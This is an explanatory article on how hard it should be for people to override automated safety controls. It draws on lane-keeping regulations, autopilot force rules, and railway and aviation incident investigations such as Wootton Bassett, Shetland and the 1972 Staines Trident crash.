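# How hard it should be for people to override automated controls, and how to design for foreseeable misuse

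## What it means to override an automated control

An override is a human action that stops or changes what an automated control is doing or would otherwise do. Automated controls brake cars and trains, hold aircraft on course and block dangerous prescriptions. All of them sometimes act wrongly, so designers give people a way to override them. People also override controls that are acting correctly, so designers make overriding harder. Engineers in aviation, rail, road vehicles, medicine and factory machinery have each had to decide how hard it should be, with different machines and accidents in mind.

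### Four ways to get past a control

EU law requires new cars to have an emergency lane-keeping system, which detects lane markings and corrects the car's path when it drifts out of its lane. Suppose a driver on a motorway sees a box in the road and swerves across a solid line. The system treats the swerve as a drift and steers back. The driver overrides it by turning the wheel harder, and the car follows the driver's steering.

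A driver who steers against a lane-keeping system overrides it, but the system stays on and will act again at the next drift. Under UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment, as published in EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the driver can override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action, for instance to avoid an unforeseen object. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on autopilots and related equipment, *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014), likewise defines an override as an action meant to oppose or alter what a function is doing "without first disengaging that function".

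Disengaging a control means switching it off, so that the human has sole control. Many cars also offer lane centring, which steers continuously, and a driver can disengage it by pressing a button. The same movement of the wheel can override the system in one car and disengage it in another. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, tested a gentle manoeuvre from one side of the lane to the other. The IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that the Ford and Nissan systems kept helping while the driver chose the position in the lane, but the General Motors and Tesla systems stopped centring the car.

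Inhibiting applies to protection systems, which are automated controls that act only to prevent a specific danger. It means stopping the system from acting until something resets it. A driver who turns off emergency lane keeping in the settings menu before leaving home has inhibited it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires the system to return to normal operation automatically every time the driver starts the car. Finally, defeating a system means getting around it in a way its designers did not provide, as a driver would by taping over the lane-keeping camera.

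Inhibiting a protection system requires more foresight than overriding it, because the person cancels interventions that have not happened yet and cannot know whether they would have been right. Someone who overrides is responding to a single intervention that they can see and feel.

### Two ways to be wrong

At any moment the control is either right or wrong, and the person either overrides it or does not. That gives four outcomes.

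| | The person overrides | The person does not override |
|---|---|---|
| **The control is wrong** | Correct override: the person prevents the harm | Missed override: the wrong action stands |
| **The control is right** | Mistaken override: the person loses the protection | Correct reliance: the control prevents the harm |

Missed overrides include cases where people try to override the automation and fail. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose automation kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. Two aircraft crashed and 346 people died. A mistaken override may look just as determined. For example, a drowsy driver may wrench the wheel against a correction that is keeping the car on the road.

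People deciding whether to override a control do not know for certain which row of the table applies. They act on a suspicion when it seems worth the effort. If a designer makes overriding take more effort, people first give up the overrides they feel least sure about. Some of those would have been mistaken and some correct, so mistaken overrides fall and missed overrides rise. How much each changes depends on how often the control is wrong and how well people can tell.

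The most extreme option is to remove the override altogether, which prevents correct overrides as well as mistaken ones. Some aircraft have hard limits on particular manoeuvres, which the pilot cannot exceed while the system is working normally. Google once designed an experimental car with no steering wheel or pedals. *Matters of Ethics, Trust, and Potential Liability for Autonomous Systems* (Brill, Bliss and colleagues, 2016) contrasts that design with the record of Google's earlier test cars, which had manual controls. Engineers had to take back control of those cars 341 times over 14 months. Most of those cases were mechanical failures, but in about a fifth the automation had made a poor decision.

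The same panel warned that designers do their employers a disservice if they fail to limit unsafe behaviour they could reasonably have foreseen. Jalaeian and colleagues argue instead that people must be able to take full control of a system because they answer for what it does. It is hard for a single override to meet both demands, since full control includes the ability to make mistakes.

Both errors can become less common at the same time if the control is right more often, or if people get better at telling when it is wrong. The lane-keeping rules contain a modest example. Drivers may lawfully cross a dashed line, and current technology cannot reliably detect whether they mean to. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/646* (2021) therefore requires a steering correction only at solid lines and just a warning at dashed ones. The Commission explains that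 needless interventions may lead drivers to switch the system off. The University of Melbourne's *Driver assist technology saves lives* supports this concern. It reports that nearly 45% of drivers say they have turned lane keeping off, and that the corrections can feel unnecessary on winding roads, in roadworks and where the markings have faded. The drawback of the Commission's choice is that a car drifting unintentionally over a dashed line may get no correction.

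### What makes an override difficult

The difficulty of overriding an automated control depends on how much force and how many steps the override takes, where the override control is, how much time the person has, what knowledge and permission they need, and what other protection the override turns off.

The European Commission limits the force a driver needs at the steering wheel to override a lane correction to 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a five-kilogram bag. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists a UN regulation based on these lane-keeping requirements as in force from 11 January 2026.

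The Commission requires at least two deliberate actions to switch the whole system off, such as selecting a menu option and then confirming it. The regulation thus keeps overriding easy and makes switching off harder, which is sensible because an override lasts for one manoeuvre, while switching off lasts for the rest of the journey.

Drivers seem less likely to turn off a lane system when doing so takes extra steps. The IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that lane systems were on in 87% of nearly 2,400 vehicles brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C., for service, up from 51% in a similar study eight years earlier. Drivers were more likely to leave a system on if its switch was in a settings menu than if it had its own button. The earlier study, the IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, found the system on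 in 86% of Volvo XC90s, where turning it off took several steps through a menu. Most of the Volvo's rivals needed one push of a button. The extra steps don't fully explain the increase, because many carmakers replaced irritating beeps with vibrations over the same years. A count of active systems also doesn't distinguish drivers who value the system from those who merely put up with it.

The steps in an override also include those needed to turn the control back on afterwards. Tesla owners have to reactivate lane centring after steering against it. In a survey of 1,260 owners, IIHS showed videos of a pickup and trailer running along the edge of the next lane. Owners whose systems stay on when they steer were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing it, and 48% less likely when the trailer had been weaving. The answers are self-reported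 and the owners had chosen their own cars, but the researchers' suggested explanation, that drivers intervene less if they have to switch the system back on each time, is plausible.

The survey also illustrates the knowledge component. Owners tended to believe that their lane centring stayed on while they steered, even if their car's system did not. A driver who is wrong about this thinks they have overridden the system when they have disengaged it, and may expect help that is no longer there.

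A railway incident in England shows how the remaining components work together. On 7 March 2015, a steam locomotive pulling 13 coaches passed a red signal near Wootton Bassett. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch's *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016) reconstructs what the crew did. The locomotive was built in 1947 but had two modern protection systems. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn before restrictive signals and certain speed restrictions, and brakes the train if the driver does not acknowledge the warning. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast.

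The driver had 2.7 seconds to press the acknowledgement button but took 4.1, so the brakes came on. (Automatic emergency braking in cars leaves even less time. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) gives 0.8 seconds before a collision as a typical point at which it acts.) Under the railway's rule book, the driver then had to stop the train at once and contact the signaller, which is close to asking permission. The crew did neither. Instead, the fireman crossed the cab and opened a valve that could release the brakes, which was behind the driving position, close to the floor.

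Opening that valve also disabled the train's other protection, because AWS and TPWS shared a control unit and neither could apply the brakes while the valve was open. As the train approached the next signal, which was red, TPWS correctly detected that it was travelling at about 53 mph, above the 45 mph limit for triggering the brakes, but the brakes did not respond. The driver saw the signal too late, and the train stopped about 550 metres past it, across a junction. A passenger train had cleared that junction 44 seconds before the steam train passed the signal. Nobody was hurt.

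The official procedure for this override required a halt, a call and a delay, but the crew could bypass it by walking a few paces and turning a valve. A plastic seal should have held the valve shut, but the fireman told investigators there was none. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch concluded that isolating the system in this way had almost certainly become accepted practice among some crews on that locomotive. The crew also could not see the most serious consequence, because both systems otherwise appeared to work normally with the valve open. A consequence that people do not notice will not deter them. In cars, the European Union guards against a single action disabling several functions. Drivers can switch off emergency braking and lane keeping only one at a time, and silencing a warning sound must leave everything else working.

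### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Much of the research on these errors uses terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. They defined "use" as a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on automation too much, and so failing to monitor it or accepting its bad decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting or underusing it, commonly because of false alarms. Designers and managers commit "abuse" when they automate a task without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with the result.

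Misuse in this sense produces missed overrides. De Winter and colleagues give the example of one of the first fatal crashes of a partly automated car, which hit the side of a truck after the driver had reportedly ignored several alerts to hold the wheel. Disuse produces mistaken overrides, but the term also covers people who never switch the automation on. Drivers who leave lane keeping off tell researchers that they can stay in the lane by themselves, or that the system annoys them.

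Safety engineers and regulators use "misuse" to mean using a product in a way its designer did not intend, and "foreseeable misuse" to mean misuse the designer could have predicted. In *Train operator fined for safety failings* (2016), ORR, Britain's rail regulator, faulted the operator at Wootton Bassett for not preventing "intentional misuse" of the protection equipment. Parasuraman and Riley would classify a crew's cutting out a working protection system as disuse, because they used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation. "Overreliance" is the less ambiguous term for what they described.

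The locomotive is also close to an example of abuse. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that the way the warning system was installed meant its warnings were not always apparent to drivers, and that this was probably one reason crews had taken to isolating it.

### Stopping a machine and removing its protection

That locomotive had two valves behind the driver's seat with opposite effects on the brakes. Closing the AWS shut-down valve cut off the warning system, but it also vented the brake pipe, so the brakes came on. Opening the isolating valve left the train free to run without automatic braking. Using either valve put the equipment out of action, and someone might say in either case that the crew had "switched it off".

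Stopping a train or a factory press without good reason wastes some time, whereas removing its protection without good reason does no harm at first but leaves the person unprotected against the next danger. For any machine that is safe when stopped, this is a reason to make stopping easy even where removing a protection is hard.

When a pilot switches off the autopilot in flight, the aircraft is still moving at several hundred kilometres an hour and somebody has to fly it. US airworthiness rules, published in the eCFR, therefore require a warning that each pilot can see and hear whenever the autopilot disengages. The state in which the automation leaves the aircraft also matters. The FAA calls an autopilot "fail passive" if its failure causes no significant change in flight path or attitude and leaves the controls balanced well enough for the pilot to take over easily. A car at motorway speed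 has a milder version of the problem, so the European Commission forbids any sudden, significant loss of steering support once the driver has overridden a lane correction.

Some aircraft have no full manual control. De Winter and colleagues note that certain military types have so little natural stability that they depend on rapid corrections by computer and cannot fly if the computer fails. In an ordinary airliner, a pilot may need to push against the autopilot before there is time to disengage it. American rules allow for this by requiring that the autopilot not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force to the controls.

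## How much force it should take to overrule an autopilot

An autopilot moves an aircraft's controls with electric motors called servos. If a servo drives the same column the pilots hold, a pilot who pulls on the column pulls against the motor, so engineers can measure the difficulty of overriding the autopilot in pounds of force.

Some autopilots disconnect when the pilot's force on the controls passes a threshold. Others stay on, but the pilot can overpower the servo, sometimes because a clutch slips. An autopilot that stays on may also trim the aircraft against the pilot's input, which is much more dangerous.

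Trim is an adjustment that lets an aircraft hold its attitude without anyone pushing or pulling on the column. Pilots use it to rest their arms, and autopilots to take steady loads off the servo. Suppose an autopilot is holding 2,000 feet and the pilot pulls the nose up. The aircraft climbs above the selected altitude, so the autopilot trims nose-down to bring it back. The pilot has to pull harder to keep climbing, and the autopilot keeps trimming. By then the aircraft is badly out of trim, and it may pitch down sharply if the pilot lets go.

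### What the American rule requires

*Flight guidance system*, section 25.1329 of the US Code of Federal Regulations' standards for large aeroplanes, starts with how pilots switch off the autopilot. Paragraph (a) requires a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel, and controls on the thrust levers to disengage the autothrust, which sets engine power. Pilots must be able to reach these controls while flying. Paragraph (b) requires the manufacturer to assess what would happen if the system failed to disengage when a pilot commanded it to.

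Paragraphs (c), (d) and (e) limit the disturbance, or "transient", that a change of control may cause. Engaging the system, switching its mode or disengaging it in normal conditions must cause at most a minor transient, which might cause passengers some discomfort. In rare or abnormal conditions, disengagement may cause at most a significant transient. Paragraph (n) defines a significant transient as one that may cause non-fatal injuries but that pilots can recover from without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

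Paragraph (j) requires a warning when the autopilot disengages, and paragraph (k) requires a less urgent alert when the autothrust disengages. Paragraph (l) prohibits the autopilot from creating a potential hazard when pilots override it. Paragraph (m) requires that pilots be able to move the thrust levers without excessive force while the autothrust is working.

The *Report on the serious incident to Saab 2000, G-LGNO* (2016), by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), includes the FAA's reasons for not fully defining "potential hazard". A pilot who overrides an engaged autopilot can leave the tail surfaces working against each other, and may lose control if they suddenly let go. The FAA nevertheless decided against prohibiting overrides, because an override might be the crew's last resort after a failure or in an emergency manoeuvre. Designers therefore have to allow for pilots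 who skip the normal procedure of pressing the disengage button before moving the controls.

The requirement on overrides dates from 2006. The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) lists the accidents that led to it. In one of them, in 1996, an American Airlines MD-11 pitched violently during a descent on autopilot, and four people were hurt. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then asked for new autopilots to prevent such upsets when pilots make manual inputs. The rule covers only new designs and significant design changes, so airlines did not have to replace the autopilots they already had.

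### From a bump to a deliberate pull

Section 25.1329 gives no figure for the override force. The equivalent rule for large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024), requires that one pilot be able to overpower the autopilot.

The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), advisory circular AC 25.1329-1C, describes one acceptable way of meeting the rule for aeroplanes. It recommends that the autopilot disconnect when a pilot applies a force "consistent with an intention to overpower" it, but stay on if a pilot gently bumps the column while getting into or out of the seat. On some aircraft types, 25 pounds at the column or wheel has proved a suitable threshold outside the approach. That is about 111 newtons, a little over twice the force EU rules let a lane-keeping system demand of a driver.

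To reduce nuisance disconnections, the FAA has accepted higher force thresholds on some aircraft for approaches, landings and go-arounds (when the crew breaks off a landing and climbs away). But a pilot who needs to take over near the ground has the least time to discover that a pull was not hard enough.

On some aircraft a pilot can move the elevator, the surface on the tail that raises or lowers the nose, with less force than it takes to disconnect the autopilot. Pilots may do this on purpose, applying light, steady pressure to "assist" the autopilot. The FAA recommends that the trim not run against the pilot in a way that would cause unacceptable motion when the autopilot disconnects. It also wants crews to know beforehand if a disconnection could cause a significant transient, a principle it calls "bark before bite".

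The upper end of the range comes from a general rule on control forces, section 25.143. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives these maximum forces for flight tests of aircraft with conventional control wheels:

| | Pitch (nose up or down) | Roll (banking) | Yaw (rudder pedals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Short term, two hands** | 75 lb | 50 lb | – |
| **Short term, one hand** | 50 lb | 25 lb | – |
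| **Short term, pedals** | – | – | 150 lb |
| **Long term** | 10 lb | 5 lb | 20 lb |

The one-handed limits are the most relevant to an override, since a pilot's other hand may be on the thrust levers. A threshold of 25 pounds is half the one-handed limit in pitch but equal to the limit in roll, so there is much less room in roll between a force that might be accidental and one that any pilot can manage.

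An autopilot needs to disconnect as well as yield, because a pilot who has to keep overpowering it may exceed the long-term force limits. If overpowering the servo takes 25 pounds, the pilot is holding two and a half times the long-term limit for pitch. Disconnecting the autopilot removes that load.

The disengagement button requires a similar compromise. The FAA wants pilots to be able to find it by touch and press it without changing their grip, but it should be hard to press by mistake when they reach for the radio or trim switches.

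### When a light push changes the mode

On 29 December 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401, a Lockheed TriStar, broke off their approach to Miami because the light confirming that the nose wheel was down had not come on. They set the autopilot to hold 2,000 feet and turned their attention to the light. A gentle push on the control column could release the altitude hold while leaving the autopilot on, and one of the pilots probably leaned on it without realising. The aircraft descended gradually into the Everglades, and about 100 people died.

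The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew's failure to watch their instruments, so the low force was only part of the cause. The effect of the push was just as important, because it changed what the autopilot was doing without turning it off, and the pilots had no reason to think they were flying the aircraft themselves. If the same push had disconnected the autopilot with a loud warning, they would have been much more likely to notice.

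Later Boeing 737s had a related problem. The AAIB describes how, on aircraft built before 2015, a pilot who pushed hard enough on the controls usually put the autopilot into "control wheel steering", a mode in which it follows the pilot's movements of the wheel. Service records indicated that crews might not recognise the change or might misinterpret it. From January 2015, Boeing built new 737s so that the same force disconnects the autopilot.

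### Thirty seconds at Nagoya

On 26 April 1994, the co-pilot of China Airlines Flight 140, an Airbus A300, was flying an approach to Nagoya, Japan, by hand and accidentally selected go-around mode. The engines increased power. The co-pilot reduced it and pushed the nose down to get back to the approach path. The commander asked the co-pilot to cancel go-around mode, but it stayed on. The co-pilot then switched on the autopilot, which engaged in go-around mode and began trimming the nose up.

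For about 30 seconds the co-pilot pushed the control column forward while the autopilot trimmed the other way. The co-pilot also tried the trim switches on the control wheel, but on the A300 they didn't work while the autopilot was on. The aircraft had no alert for the growing conflict. By the time the autopilot was off, the nose was so high that an automatic protection against stalling added thrust, which raised the nose further. The commander took over and pushed the column to its forward limit, but the aircraft kept climbing, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

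The autopilot was working as designed, in a mode the co-pilot had selected by mistake. An override has to work in this situation as well as after a technical failure, because in both cases the pilot needs the aircraft to stop what it is doing.

The NTSB recommended that the autopilots of the A300 and the similar A310 disconnect when a pilot applies a specified force to the controls, whatever the altitude or mode. The FAA later required this change. According to the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2006), the accident also prompted the FAA study of crews and automation that led to the new rules.

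Another manufacturer, Fokker, used a different remedy. In November 2000 the crew of a Fokker 100 approaching Paris found the elevator jammed, probably by ice. The ice cleared, but the autopilot was trimming the nose up. Neither pilot remembered engaging it. The pilots needed almost full forward column to stay level, and the commander had passengers moved to the front of the cabin to help bring the nose down. Dutch regulators found at least ten cases of crews overpowering the autopilot on the Fokker 70 and 100. They ordered a modification that disconnects the autopilot when a pilot operates the trim switches for more than 1.5 seconds. By April 2015 Fokker had received no further reports of such incidents.

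### Lightning over Shetland

The Saab 2000, a twin-engined turboprop, retained the features that had caused trouble on the A300. On the evening of 15 December 2014, lightning struck one carrying 33 people at 2,000 feet near Sumburgh Airport in Shetland. The commander began pulling the nose up, but the autopilot was still on and holding 2,000 feet. He had expected a lightning strike to disconnect it, as it had in his simulator training on an older Saab, and both pilots later remembered hearing the disconnection tone.

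Overpowering the autopilot's servos took about 25 pounds of extra force in pitch and about 50 pounds in roll. The aircraft climbed, but each time the pilots pulled harder, the autopilot trimmed further nose-down. The commander remembered using the trim switches, which had no effect. At 4,000 feet the pilots were pulling with more than 80 pounds of force, above the two-handed limit in the American rules, and the column was almost fully back.

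Pulling harder would not have solved the problem, because at high speed the trim could move the Saab's elevator further than the column could. The trim could move it up to 10 degrees nose-down, against 6.4 degrees nose-up with the column fully back. The nose dropped, and the aircraft was descending at 9,500 feet per minute at its fastest. It recovered 1,100 feet above the sea, and nobody was hurt. By luck, a momentary fault in the data from one of the flight computers had disconnected the autopilot near the start of the dive, which allowed the pilots' own trim inputs to work.

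The AAIB calculated that an autopilot designed to disconnect at about 25 pounds of force would have done so about 20 seconds after the lightning strike, as the aircraft climbed through 2,200 feet. The pilots would then have kept control. The force needed to overpower the servo was therefore reasonable in itself, but applying it gave the pilots only temporary control of the elevator while the autopilot kept control of the trim.

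The AAIB compared 22 airliner types and found that only the Saab 2000 still had three features together:

- Force on the column moved the elevator without disconnecting the autopilot.
- The autopilot could trim against the pilot.
- The main trim switches did nothing while it was engaged.

Other manufacturers had prevented the combination in different ways. On Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, a push on the sidestick doesn't affect the flight path until it is strong enough to disconnect the autopilot. On ATR turboprops built since 1993, 22 pounds of force on the column disconnects the autopilot. The Boeing 747, 757 and 767 let the pilot overpower a single engaged autopilot but prevent it from trimming against the pilot.

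Saab could not document why it had designed the system as it did. It said the autopilot's manufacturer had decided to disable the trim switches, and the manufacturer said Saab had. Saab still defended the design, arguing that there would be more accidental disconnections if the trim switches disconnected the autopilot, and that with so disoriented a crew the incident might have ended worse. Sweden's accident investigation authority, SHK, added that the aircraft had been properly certified and had behaved as designed, which is true but doesn't settle whether the design was good. The FAA told the AAIB that it did not think the Saab would meet the current rule, which came in 12 years after the aircraft's certification.

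### Disconnect or warn?

For autopilots that do not disconnect under force, the FAA's 2014 guidance let manufacturers address the hazard with a suitable alert and a crew procedure. The Saab had both. A letter "P" flashed on the pilots' displays when they opposed the autopilot in pitch. If they kept opposing it for ten seconds, a caution message appeared with a flashing light and a chime. The letters "AP" also stayed green while the autopilot was engaged, but merely turned white when it disengaged. The commander did not know what the "P" meant and remembered none of the cautions.

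A crew struggling with the controls is less likely to notice a caution. The AAIB cites a simulator experiment by Dehais and colleagues (2013), who told 28 pilots to expect one of several problems and played them the warnings in advance. All the pilots then had a landing gear failure, and half also had to deal with windshear, a sudden change in the wind. In the windshear group, 57% did not notice the gear warning sound, while everyone in the other group did.

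The AAIB recommended that regulators require autopilots to disconnect under a significant force, stop accepting alerts as a substitute for this, and ban trim that opposes the crew. *SAAB 2000, G-LGNO* records the regulators' replies up to July 2024. EASA first answered that modifying the Saab's autopilot to disconnect under force would be disproportionate. It later issued a directive on the aircraft, and by May 2021 it had revised its guidance to discourage opposing trim. The revised guidance still accepted an alert and a procedure as mitigation if the manufacturer could show that the alert was effective. The AAIB rated this "Not Adequate", saying the Saab incident had shown that alerts cannot overcome people's "normal, foreseeable and instinctive reactions".

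The FAA at first objected that having the autopilot disconnect under force might not be feasible on older designs. In June 2024 it told the AAIB that it had adopted the recommendation in the final version of its revised circular. The current circular is the FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014).

The AAIB's argument is stronger. Crews mostly override an autopilot when something has surprised them, which is when they are least likely to take in an alert. The AAIB knew of no serious incident caused by an autopilot that disconnects under force, although its survey did not cover every type. Letting pilots disconnect the autopilot with the trim switches is a weaker substitute, because they have to think to use them. In a 2007 incident near Bournemouth, the pilots of a Boeing 737 whose autopilot had already disconnected pushed the column fully forward but did not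 touch the trim switches for 50 seconds.

### Knowing who is flying

These cases support a design in which any pilot can apply the force needed for a deliberate override, an accidental touch changes nothing, and the aircraft makes any change of control obvious to the crew.

A later incident shows that a problem with the disconnection announcement can mislead pilots even when the autopilot has disconnected. On 26 January 2016 a BAe ATP, a cargo turboprop, was approaching Guernsey at night in a strong crosswind. The co-pilot, who had finished training on the aircraft the month before, pressed the disengage button several times but never heard the tone that confirms disconnection, and the controls felt stiff. The commander pressed his own buttons and heard nothing either. About 25 seconds after the first attempt, close to the runway, the crew began a go-around because they believed the autopilot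 was still on.

The AAIB (2016) found from the flight data that the autopilot disengaged 220 feet above the airfield, at about the time the co-pilot first pressed the button. The tone may have sounded without either pilot registering it, but the investigators could not check because maintenance staff had let the cockpit recording be overwritten. Neither pilot looked at the display that would have shown the autopilot's status, and checking it was not part of the airline's procedures.

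In the ATP, the force needed to move the control column is a clue to whether the autopilot is engaged. A pilot can overpower the autopilot by applying more than 50 pounds to the column, the limit for one-handed force in the American rules, but this does not disconnect it. At Guernsey, one hand was enough to raise the nose, which fits the recorded data. In a simulator three weeks later, the co-pilot needed both hands to do so against an engaged autopilot. The AAIB still could not exclude an intermittent fault, because the recorder also showed both autopilots engaging briefly during the climb for no known reason.

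The ATP's left and right elevators separated during the go-around climb. Its two control columns normally move together, but a 100-pound difference in the force on them separates the elevators, so that the crew can still fly if one side jams. The co-pilot may have pushed that hard against nose-up trim, or the two pilots may briefly have moved their columns in opposite directions. The crew's struggle with what they took to be a control problem had triggered a mechanism meant for a mechanical jam. They realised that the autopilot was not engaged only after levelling off at 2,000 feet.

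Their suspicion had some basis. In 1991 another ATP crew had reported that none of the usual controls would disengage the autopilot, and they had to pull its circuit breaker. Engineers later found a fault in a trim switch. If a manufacturer's safety assessment shows a need for an alternative means of disengagement, the manufacturer must provide one, and the FAA does not accept a circuit breaker for this purpose.

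After the Shetland incident, the Saab's operator, Loganair, required both pilots to announce every autopilot disconnection. According to the AAIB, the pilot flying now presses the disconnect button, even if the disconnection was automatic, and says "Autopilot Disconnect". The other pilot checks the indicator and the switches, then repeats the words.

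## Stall protection and the pilots who overrode it

The pilots at Nagoya and over Shetland had good reason to fight the autopilot. But on 18 June 1972, the crew of a British airliner switched off a stall protection system that was working properly, and they crashed 22 seconds later.

The aircraft was a Hawker Siddeley Trident, a three-engined jet that British European Airways (BEA) was flying from London Heathrow to Brussels. It crashed in a field near Staines, killing all 118 people on board. The AAIB's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the causes and circumstances* (1973) gives the findings of an inquiry led by Geoffrey Lane. Data from two flight recorders let the inquiry follow the aircraft second by second, but without a recording of the crew's voices, it had to infer what the pilots were thinking.

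### The shaker, the pusher and the lever

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, so that the air stops flowing smoothly over it and it loses lift. In older airliners, pilots could usually feel a stall coming because disturbed air made the aircraft buffet. The buffeting was part of the stall, so it could not be a false alarm. If the pilots did nothing, the nose dropped, which started the recovery.

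Making the Trident more efficient largely removed these signs. With the wing set for take-off, the aircraft did not buffet before a stall. When it stalled, the nose dipped slightly and then rose quickly, which made the stall worse. Hawker Siddeley therefore added two devices to imitate the older aircraft. A stick shaker vibrated both control columns while the wing was still several degrees short of the stall. If the pilots did not lower the nose, a stick pusher powered by compressed air forced the columns forward just before the stall.

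A probe on each side of the fuselage measured the angle of the airflow. Either probe could set off the shaker, but the pusher operated only if both agreed. A false shake is a nuisance, whereas a false push close to the ground could be fatal, so it made sense to require more evidence for the push.

The pusher let go once the angle decreased, and pushed again if the angle increased. Pilots could stop this by pulling the "stall recovery override lever", on the captain's side of the central pedestal. Despite its name, the lever disabled the pusher rather than only overriding a single push.

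The accident began with a different lever on the same pedestal, which worked the droops, movable sections of the wing's front edge that pilots extended to fly slowly. At a weight of 50,000 kilograms, retracting the droops raised the Trident's stalling speed by about 30 knots. A placard beside the lever gave 225 knots as the lowest speed for retracting them.

### From the droop lever to the ground

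The Trident was climbing through cloud and turbulence, and its crew could not see outside. The inquiry timed events in seconds from when the pilots released the brakes.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| **44** | The aircraft leaves the runway at 145 knots. |
| **63** | The crew engages the autopilot at 355 feet and 170 knots. |
| **93** | The crew raises the flaps and reduces thrust to limit noise. |
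| **105** | The speed has fallen to 157 knots, 20 below the target. |
| **114** | Someone retracts the droops at 162 knots and 1,772 feet. |
| **116** | The pusher operates and the autopilot disconnects. |
| **124** | Second push. |
| **127** | Third push. |
| **128** | Someone pulls the override lever. |
| **150** | The aircraft hits the ground. |

When the droops were retracted at second 114, the aircraft was turning and flying about 60 knots too slowly for that. The retraction put it into the stalling range with no change of attitude. In under three seconds the crew got a warning light for the droops being out of position, several other lights, the stick shake, the stick push and the autopilot-disconnect alarm. When members of the inquiry tried the sequence in a simulator, the pilot at the controls missed the lights despite knowing what was coming, because the airspeed, the attitude and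 the moving column took all their attention.

Each push from the stick pusher lowered the nose, but the trim stayed where the autopilot had left it, so the nose came up again. After someone disabled the pusher, the aircraft pitched up rapidly and entered a deep stall from which no crew could have recovered at that height.

The inquiry could not establish who moved either lever. The captain, who was flying, had severe heart disease, and a diseased artery had started to bleed in the last two hours of his life. The inquiry's "least unlikely" explanation was that pain had clouded his judgement and he mistook the droop lever for the flap lever. The co-pilot, aged 22, had flown only 29 hours in that role. A third pilot should have noticed the low speed and the movement of the lever, but an off-duty captain sitting nearby may have distracted him.

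Hawker Siddeley told the inquiry that the crew could have recovered in several ways. They could have extended the droops again at any time before inhibiting the pusher, or held the column forward after a push. They could also have let the pusher keep working until the aircraft reached 200 knots, although the inquiry thought no crew would do this. All of these would have required the pilots to believe the aircraft was close to stalling.

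### How often the pusher had been wrong

Some witnesses suggested that Trident pilots thought the stall devices were unreliable, so the inquiry examined BEA's records. It found ten incidents between 1965 and 1973 in which the pusher operated, including the Staines accident. One happened on the ground and another at 60 knots during a take-off run.

Of the eight incidents in flight, four were certainly genuine and a fifth, during training, very probably was. The other three were spurious: two involved the same aircraft in February 1966, and the third came after the Staines accident. According to the AAIB report, no false push occurred in flight in the six and a half years before that accident, so a pilot would have been right to trust every push during that time.

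The shaker operated much more often. BEA recorded 1.7 shaker incidents per thousand flying hours in 1966 and 0.65 in 1972, when a pilot could expect one about every three years. These figures don't measure the rate of false alarms, because pilots mostly reported shakes they believed to be false and were sometimes mistaken. Two realised while giving evidence that the warnings they were describing had probably been genuine.

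The pusher thus had a much better record than the shaker, but pilots had little chance to learn this because hardly any had felt a push in flight outside training. The inquiry doubted that BEA had done enough to point out the difference between the one-probe shaker and the two-probe pusher, although pilots could have worked it out from the flight manual. If pilots thought of the two devices as one system, false shakes would have damaged their trust in the pusher as well.

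### What pilots said and what they did

Childs, an experienced Trident captain, had been worried about this before the accident. Before flights, he regularly asked his pilots how they would react to the stall warning. More than half said they would pull the override lever as soon as they felt the shaker. Fewer than a quarter said they would act to prevent a stall. Childs thought the rest had heard about incidents in the Trident's early days and feared that a false push would crash the aircraft.

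He took his concern to four of BEA's flight managers and a government inspector. The managers who remembered the visit had only a vague idea of what he had said. The inquiry suspected that they had thought he complained too readily.

After the accident, BEA questioned 21 captains who had seen a co-pilot react to an actual stall warning. All 21 were satisfied with the co-pilot's response, which in every case was to lower the angle of the wing, add power or both.

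The inquiry could not fully explain the contrast and had doubts about both results. The co-pilots may have thought Childs was testing them on malfunctions and given the answer they believed he wanted. The captains spoke after a crash that killed 118 people, which may have affected their answers.

The two results can be reconciled, because Childs asked mostly about an imagined event and BEA asked about real ones. All the pilots in Childs's group who had been through an incident were in the minority who answered correctly. Pilots who had felt a genuine warning probably knew how to respond, while many of the rest were probably repeating something they had heard. Neither survey covered the situation at Staines, where the push came almost at the same moment as the shake.

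### Why the inquiry called the decision inevitable

BEA had taught its pilots to expect a gradual stall. In the simulator they closed the throttles and eased the column back until the shaker operated and, some time later, the pusher did too. The instructors' notes said that the pusher always came after the stall warning. According to the AAIB report, this implied that pilots would always have adequate warning before a push.

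Retracting the droops at low speed produces a different kind of stall, in which the aircraft's speed and attitude stay the same but the speed it needs to avoid stalling suddenly rises. No airline was teaching pilots about this at the time. The Trident's crew had a normal attitude, a speed that would have been safe with the droops out, and no reason to think anyone had moved them. Their only cue to act was the pusher, which was forcing the nose down less than 2,000 feet above the ground.

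The inquiry wrote that if somebody had asked the crew why they were not flying a recovery, they would surely have replied, "a recovery from what?" Obeying the pusher would have required "greater faith in the stall recovery system than could be expected of ...". The inquiry concluded that, given what they knew, their decision to inhibit the pusher was "inevitable".

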